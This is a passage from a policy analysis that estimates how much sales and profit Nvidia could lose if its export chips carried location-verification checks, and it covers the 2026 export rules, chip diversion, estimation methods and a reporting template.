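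These conditions probably didn't cause the approvals, because President Trump had said he would allow H200 sales before BIS wrote the conditions. The approved buyers also include companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military, which suggests that officials were not reserving licences for the customers they trusted most. Even with licences available, Chinese customers had bought only about 130,000 H200s by late October, judging by Nvidia's revenue, largely because Beijing restricted imports.

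Malaysia's experience is discouraging for anyone expecting a reward for preventing chip diversion. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton praised Malaysian officials for cracking down on diversion to protect their access to American chips (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025). He also suggested testing software checks there and offering faster customs clearance to chips that had them. Thirteen months later, the US started requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia.

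### What the November 2026 rule cost

BIS published that requirement in a broader rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two parts that matter for chip sales. First, exporters need a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Second, citing the risk of diversion, BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, but exporters must report those sales.

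Within about a week, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing its chips to all of these countries except Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt. It was unclear whether it would be temporary.

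Nobody has published a figure for the sales affected, but if these countries accounted for just 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, a three-month halt would delay about $1.1 billion in sales. That is more than 80 times the top of CSIS's range for the verification servers, $12.5 million a year. Local losses could also be large. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts warned that tighter scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

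Location checks could plausibly replace the five-country requirement, since BIS justified it by the risk of diversion. They could do little to replace the remote-access restriction, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese company without leaving its permitted location. A cloud company could show who its customers are by giving officials its records. If officials wanted proof from the chip itself, the vendor would need something closer to workload attestation, which would worry buyers much more than location checks. A vendor that regained sales this way could therefore lose others because buyers distrusted its chips.

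Some of these lost sales may never return. Martin reported that Nvidia plans to apply the remote-access restrictions worldwide, which would limit its cloud customers' Chinese business even in countries where exporters don't need a licence. A cloud company that can't rent chips to Chinese AI developers will probably buy fewer chips.

Verification is better for sales than blunter rules only if it replaces them. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act and BIS kept its November rule, vendors would bear the costs of both. Commerce may also be unable to guarantee by itself that one would replace the other. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, and Semafor reports that the White House has opposed the Act.

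Foreign governments may want some of the information that verification produces. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules without proper records of who buys chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). If Commerce shared the Malaysian part of the records the Act would let it keep, a location check might feel less like foreign surveillance, at least to the Malaysian government.

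Nvidia announced compulsory monitoring for non-American neoclouds four days after the reports of halted shipments. This requirement could soon test whether location checks lead to better access. If BIS licenses sales to monitored neoclouds in Malaysia faster than sales to similar unmonitored buyers, that would be the first good evidence that they do.

### Revenue from diverted chips

Smugglers' front companies pay for their chips, so a location check that works will cost the vendor some revenue. The rule is meant to block these sales. A study should still report the lost revenue, because it helps explain why a vendor might resist the check, but should list it separately from sales lost through distrust. If the two were combined, a check would look more harmful the more smuggling it stopped.

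The amount could be large. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, went to China illegally in 2024. That is roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, which may include the rest of the server or a smuggler's mark-up. At $25,000 a chip, the vendors' share would be $3.5 billion. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, which would be about $5.6 billion a year at the same price.

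Individual cases make such totals plausible. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that senators later asked Huang about, imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and was under investigation by March, according to Cotton and Huizenga. Adding these sums to the national estimates could count some chips twice. Nobody has shown that all of Megaspeed's hardware was diverted, and part of the price of a server goes to companies other than Nvidia.

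No check would stop all of this trade. In the March case, the accused allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then stuck the labels on dummies to fool auditors. A timed location check would be harder to fool this way, because a dummy server can't sign the reply with the missing chip's secret key. But smugglers could still disconnect the real chips.

The vendor would also lose less than the full value of the diverted chips. Suppose smugglers would buy 225,000 chips a year and a check prevents 60% of those purchases. Before any resales, the vendor loses $3.4 billion of revenue. If it sells 80% of the unsold chips to legal customers at the same price, the loss falls to about $675 million. While supply is short, the vendor might sell nearly all of them and lose almost nothing.

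This line should count only sales of illegally diverted chips. If a false alarm leads an honest customer to cancel an order, the vendor has lost a legitimate sale. Sales to overseas cloud companies that would have used the chips to serve Chinese customers legally before November 2026 are also legitimate. The remote-access rule ended those sales, and a location check would not have detected anything wrong with them.

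## How a feasibility study can price lost sales and distrust

A study can combine the sales a feature loses and the sales it adds in one calculation:

yearly cost = sum over markets of (baseline revenue × profit margin × extra share lost) − profit from sales the feature makes possible

A market here means any group of buyers likely to react the same way, such as state-backed projects in the Gulf or American cloud companies with data centres in Europe. Baseline revenue is what the vendor would earn from those buyers without the feature, given that year's export rules and rival chips.

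When a vendor loses a sale, the part of the price it loses is the profit margin. Gross margin is usually the right measure, because losing an order saves the cost of making the chips but not the cost of designing them. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026 and expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

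The extra share lost is the difference between two forecasts for the same period:

extra share lost = (sales forecast without the feature − sales forecast with it) ÷ sales forecast without it

Suppose a vendor sold $12 billion of chips in a region last year. A rival has since improved and export rules have tightened, so the vendor expects to sell $10 billion next year without the feature. With the feature, it expects to sell $9.9 billion, which is 1% less. An analyst who compared next year with last year would find a 17.5% drop and blame the feature for losses that would have happened anyway.

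Some wary customers will stay but demand a discount, and a discount costs more than losing the same percentage of sales. If a vendor with $50 billion of sales and a 70% margin loses 1% of those sales, it loses $350 million of profit. If it cuts its prices by 1%, it loses $500 million, because it still has to make every chip. To include a discount in the formula, an analyst can divide it by the margin, so a 1% price cut counts as losing about another 1.4% of sales. Audits and other assurances are simpler, since their cost can be added directly to the total.

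Later years need discounting, because the vendor could invest money it has today:

present value = sum over years of (cost in year *t* ÷ (1 + discount rate)ᵗ)

At a rate of 8%, a loss of $350 million five years from now has a present value of $238 million.

### A 1% loss compared with the server bill

The following numbers are illustrative. A vendor has $50 billion a year of permitted foreign revenue and a margin of 70%, and a location check causes it to lose an extra 1% of those sales:

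$50 billion × 70% × 1% = $350 million a year

CSIS estimated that the verification servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the lost profit would be 28 to 140 times that amount.

The 1% is invented, but an analyst can also run the calculation backwards and ask how small a loss would merely equal the server bill:

break-even share = yearly engineering cost ÷ (baseline revenue × profit margin)

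The answer is between 0.007% and 0.036% of sales, or roughly 140 to 710 chips out of two million at $25,000 a chip. Losing one medium-sized customer could reduce sales by that much.

The server bill is too small to determine whether a location check is worth having, but that doesn't mean the check would lose more money than it costs to run. If the check led Commerce to license just 710 more chips a year, the extra profit would pay for the servers.

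### Five ways to estimate the extra share

An analyst can estimate a starting rate from a past dispute by dividing the sales lost by the sales that were at risk. In the 2007 government study of satellite export rules, companies blamed the rules for losses equal to about 17% of their foreign sales. The rate for cloud services after the 2013 surveillance disclosures appears to be much lower. ITIF's forecast of $22 billion in losses over three years assumed that American companies would lose about 10% of the foreign market, which implies a market of roughly $220 billion. Forrester later estimated the actual cloud loss at just over $500 million, or about 0.2% of that market.

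The range of 0.2% to 17% is very wide, and both ends are probably too high for a simple location check, because people tend to remember the costly disputes.

**Share-price studies** use investors' reactions to news to estimate how much value the vendor lost. The analyst needs daily share prices, a market index and the exact time when investors learned the news. Analysts usually estimate how the vendor's shares normally move with the market, subtract that movement from the percentage change on the day of the news, and multiply the remainder by the company's market value. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues studied investors' reactions to news about the 2013 surveillance disclosures.

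Nvidia is so large that its share price is unlikely to give a clear measure of the loss. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia paid $19.7 billion for 94 million of its own shares, or about $210 each, which values the company at roughly $5 trillion. A permanent loss of $350 million a year, discounted at 8%, is worth $4.4 billion, or 0.09% of that value. If the shares moved by 2% on an ordinary day, that movement would be more than 20 times the effect of the loss. Different pieces of news also tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nvidia announced the end of its H200 sales to China on the same day as its quarterly results, five days after its chief executive resigned.

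**Surveys with priced choices** ask buyers to choose between realistic offers. A cloud company might see one chip at $25,000 with no location check, another at $24,000 with a check run from American servers, and a third at $24,500 with a yearly audit. From enough of these choices, a statistician can estimate what discount would make up for each feature. John Hauser, a marketing professor at MIT, ran such a survey for Apple's 2012 patent case against Samsung. He estimated that buyers of a $199 phone would pay about $100 more for features covered by three Apple patents.

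That seems like a lot for three features, and it illustrates the main bias, which is that people answering a survey don't spend real money. Buyers of AI chips would also know why they were being asked, so a company that disliked the Chip Security Act could claim that it would never accept a check, and lose nothing by saying so. The survey would also miss government bans unless the officials who decide on them took part. It is still probably the best way to compare designs, since a general dislike of American rules would affect the answers about every design.

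**Premiums for sovereign cloud services** show what customers pay to avoid foreign control. The analyst needs the prices of similar services with and without local control, and the number of customers who choose each. From 2016 Microsoft offered a German version of its cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft charged up to about 25% more for this version and stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

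Few customers bought the German service at a 25% premium, which suggests that most valued protection from American access at less than that, though the service also lacked some features of the ordinary one. The price alone would therefore probably overstate their distrust. The main source of bias is that a premium reflects the vendor's cost of running a separate service as well as the customer's fear. Customers who pay it are also unusually worried, so a study of them alone would exaggerate everyone else's distrust.

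**Structured expert forecasts** can cover government decisions, which the other methods mostly miss. The analyst needs a panel that includes people who know how foreign governments buy computers, and questions with clear answers and dates. One question could be whether any government outside China will exclude chips with compulsory location checks from a public tender by the end of 2029. Each expert would answer twice, once assuming Congress passes the Act and once assuming it doesn't. The best-known model is the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It won partly by scoring forecasters' accuracy and giving more weight to those with good records.

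The panel could never check its estimate of the difference, because Congress will either pass the Act or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be tested. The forecasts may also differ for reasons other than the Act's effects. Congress is more likely to pass the Act after a smuggling scandal, and a scandal could also lead to tighter export rules. The organisers would have to tell the experts to hold those rules constant, which the experts might not be able to do.

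Nvidia could soon have better evidence than any of these methods provide. It made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for non-American neoclouds but not for American ones, so it could compare how the two groups' orders changed after the announcement. The November export rule complicates this comparison, because it took effect 11 days before the announcement and affects foreign companies more. Cancelled orders would be a better measure than shipments, since another customer would probably take any chips that a neocloud refused.

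For now, a study could start from past cases, compare designs with a survey that asks people to choose between options at different prices, and ask forecasters about bans. Share prices are the least useful evidence for a company of Nvidia's size.

### The calculation with Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's published accounts don't show where its chips end up. The company sorts revenue by the location of each direct customer's headquarters, and warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. Many direct customers build servers for other companies, which probably explains most of the revenue from Taiwan.

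Nvidia's revenue from a given country depends heavily on whether sales are sorted by the customer's billing address or headquarters. For the quarter to July 2025, its revenue from China was $2.8 billion by billing address and $4.0 billion by headquarters. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion that quarter, but sorting by headquarters leaves less than $1 billion for every country outside the United States, Taiwan and China.

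The estimate also depends on the period chosen. Customers with headquarters outside the United States brought in $66.3 billion in fiscal 2026, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and $54.0 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Within that half, revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the first quarter to $27.0 billion in the second. Multiplying one quarter by four would therefore be risky, so the table below doubles the figures for the half-year to 26 July 2026, the latest period with a regional split.

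The third column gives the assumed share of revenue from AI chips that end up outside both the United States and China. The low, middle and high cases assume foreign buyers cut their purchases by an extra 0.2%, 2% and 17%. The low and high figures come from the cloud and satellite cases, and the middle one is roughly their geometric mean. American companies' purchases for data centres abroad fall by only a tenth as much, because their government can already give them orders directly. The calculation uses a margin of 72%.

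| Customer's headquarters | Revenue per year | Covered exports (assumed) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $247.7 billion | $49.5 billion (20%) | $7 million | $71 million | $0.61 billion |
| Taiwan | $78.0 billion | $26.0 billion (a third) | $37 million | $374 million | $3.18 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $24.9 billion | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Other | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion (all) | $7 million | $74 million | $0.63 billion |
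| Total lost profit per year | $355.7 billion | $80.7 billion | $52 million | $520 million | $4.4 billion |
| Total if Nvidia resells 80% of refused chips | | | $10 million | $104 million | $0.9 billion |

(Rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.)

Before resales, even the low case is about four times CSIS's highest figure for the servers. After resales it falls to $10 million, slightly less than that figure. Lost sales matter more than engineering in most of the table, but not in every case.

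The middle case is a midpoint, not a best guess. Buyers outside China have shown little public sign of rejecting American chips over tracking, so the low case seems more realistic for a check that can only locate a chip. A kill switch could plausibly reach the high case.

These totals are also based on old sales. Nvidia earned $177.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and $115.8 billion in the third quarter, and it forecasts about $130 billion for the fourth, for a total of about $424 billion. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to grow by roughly 75% in fiscal 2028. That would bring annual revenue to about $740 billion, and every loss in the table would roughly double if the mix of customers stayed the same.

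### What would change the answer

A shortage of chips can reduce the loss almost to zero. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reported that in August 2026 Nvidia could supply only about 70% of what its customers wanted. The covered exports in the table make up about 23% of Nvidia's revenue. If they make up the same share of demand, Nvidia could lose all of those buyers and still have more orders than chips. But some of the remaining customers would lack the power, buildings or money to take more chips straight away.

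Rental prices also suggest a severe shortage. According to a Chinese translation of Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. In such a shortage, a buyer who disliked a location check would have few alternatives.

But the shortage may end too soon to help. Kress expected it to last until at least early 2028, and the Chip Security Act's requirement might not start until December 2027 even if Congress passes the bill this month. Nvidia could then have spare chips just as customers began to object.

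A surplus of chips would also make each lost sale cost more. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If Nvidia has to pay for parts whether or not it sells the chips, a lost sale costs it nearly the full price, as happened with the H20s it wrote off, instead of 72% of the price. This would raise the figures in the table by up to 39%.

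The table shows zero for China because a closed market adds nothing to the loss, but a study should still allow for the chance that the market reopens. In the earlier example, a location check halved a 20% chance of renewed H200 sales, for an expected loss of $960 million a year in revenue. At a 72% margin, that would be about $690 million in lost profit, more than the total for the middle case, although the 25% tariff could reduce the lost profit to $450 million.

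The extra share of sales lost to the feature grows as rivals improve, because suspicious buyers can leave only if an alternative exists. In the example with $50 billion of revenue, a steady 1% loss over five years has a present value of $1.4 billion at a discount rate of 8%. If the loss instead grows from 1% in the first year to 5% in the fifth, the present value is $4.0 billion. Both forecasts should still include the sales that rivals would have won without the feature.

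This matters most for stronger features, which would arrive later. Ansari points out that chip manufacturing might stay concentrated in a few places only for about as long as it takes to develop and deploy on-chip meters and off-switches. If so, these features would become common just as foreign buyers gained real alternatives, and a study that assumed those buyers would react as today's buyers do would be too optimistic.

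Other governments could also copy a ban. Suppose the $50 billion comes from ten equal markets, each with a 1% chance of a ban in a given year. The expected loss is again $350 million, but there is a 90% chance that the vendor faces no bans and loses nothing. Otherwise, it usually loses one market, worth $3.5 billion of profit. If each remaining government has a 20% chance of copying a ban, the expected loss rises to about $950 million. The most likely loss is still zero, so a study should report the bad cases as well as the average.

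Discounts could spread in a similar way because, according to the translated earnings call, Nvidia charges its customers uniform prices. A 1% discount on the $5.1 billion of sales to "other" customers in the table would cost Nvidia $51 million, but it would lose $807 million if it had to offer the same discount on all covered exports.

### Whose cost it is

The formula gives the cost to one vendor, which can differ greatly from the cost to the United States or to the world. Suppose a customer cancels a $100 million order from Nvidia. At a 72% margin, Nvidia loses $72 million. If the customer buys from another American chipmaker with a 50% margin, that company gains $50 million, and the United States loses about $22 million.

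If the customer buys from a Chinese company instead, the price is still $100 million, but the chips cost $60 million to make and their poorer performance costs the customer another $10 million. Nvidia loses $72 million, the Chinese company gains $40 million and the customer loses $10 million, so the world is $42 million worse off. Americans lose up to $72 million. At Nvidia's recent tax rate of 16.5%, about $12 million of that would have gone in tax, and the rest would have belonged to shareholders, some of whom live abroad.

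A legislator should care mainly about the cost to the United States, and should compare it with the security benefit of keeping chips away from China. That benefit doesn't appear in Nvidia's accounts, so a study that subtracts it from Nvidia's lost profit mixes a national benefit with a company's loss. A study that presents Nvidia's lost profit as the national cost will usually overstate that cost.

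### Losses that belong somewhere else

Sales lost to export controls are the easiest to double count. If Commerce would refuse a licence with or without the feature, the sale is missing from both forecasts, so it isn't a cost of the feature. The feature's cost therefore excludes the $10.5 billion of H20 revenue that Nvidia lost or expected to lose between April and July 2025 because of the US licence requirement, and any sales lost because of the November 2026 rule.

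The baseline in the table above comes from the first half of fiscal 2027, before Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. An analyst who added the cost of that halt to the totals would count some chips twice. Analysts writing a study now should remove the halted sales from the baseline, or include only the part they expect Commerce to license.

Gains need the same care. If the baseline assumes that exports to Malaysia will continue, a study can't also count those exports as a benefit of location checks. It has to forecast what the Commerce Department would do without the checks and use that forecast throughout.

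Sales along the supply chain can also overlap. One cancelled server order may appear as lost revenue for Nvidia, the manufacturer that assembles the server and the company that sells it. Each loses some profit, but adding up their lost revenues would count the price of the chip three times.

### Whether a rough number is worse than none

An engineer could reasonably object that a range from $52 million to $4.4 billion is too wide to be useful, and that people will quote whichever end suits them. People similarly quoted Forrester's $180 billion warning about the surveillance disclosures without its condition.

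But leaving the number out also creates bias, because readers tend to treat a missing cost as zero. Commerce would probably need an estimate to waive the Act's requirements, so someone may have to produce one eventually. A careful range published in advance would probably be better than one produced in a hurry by officials or lobbyists.

Break-even points avoid much of the difficulty because they don't require a forecast of how buyers will react. With the covered exports in the table, a second network of servers in buyers' own regions would cost $12.5 million a year and pay for itself if it reduced the extra share by 0.02 percentage points. An analyst who is very unsure whether the extra share is 0.2% or 2% can still conclude that the second network is worth trying, at least while Nvidia can't resell most of the refused chips.

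A rough estimate is worse than none if a study gives it as a single figure or doesn't explain where it came from. If the evidence can't support a range, the study should publish the break-even share, leave the rest blank, and explain that blank doesn't mean zero.

### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for a timed location check on Nvidia's exports, using the assumptions above.

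| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | What it can do and who controls it | Locates a chip but can't stop it; Commerce sets the rules |
| Whose cost | Vendor, country or world | Nvidia |
| Baseline | Period, markets and export rules | $80.7 billion a year outside the US and China, before the November 2026 rule |
| Margin | Gross margin, and whether the vendor has spare stock | 72%; no spare stock |
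| Extra share lost | A range and its source | 0.2%, 2% or 17% for foreign buyers, and a tenth of that for American companies abroad; past cases |
| Yearly loss | Before and after resales | $52 million, $520 million or $4.4 billion; a fifth of that if Nvidia resells 80% |
| Present value | Number of years and discount rate | $2.1 billion for the middle case before resales, over five years at 8% |
| Sales gained | Only sales that regulators would otherwise block | No estimate; a 0.9% rise in covered exports would cancel the middle case |
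| Diverted chips | Revenue from illegal sales that the feature stops, listed separately | Not in the total |
| Engineering cost | Yearly cost and break-even share | $2.5 million to $12.5 million for servers; 0.004% to 0.02% of covered exports |
| Left out | Anything that could change the conclusion | Discounts, bans that spread, and a reopened Chinese market |
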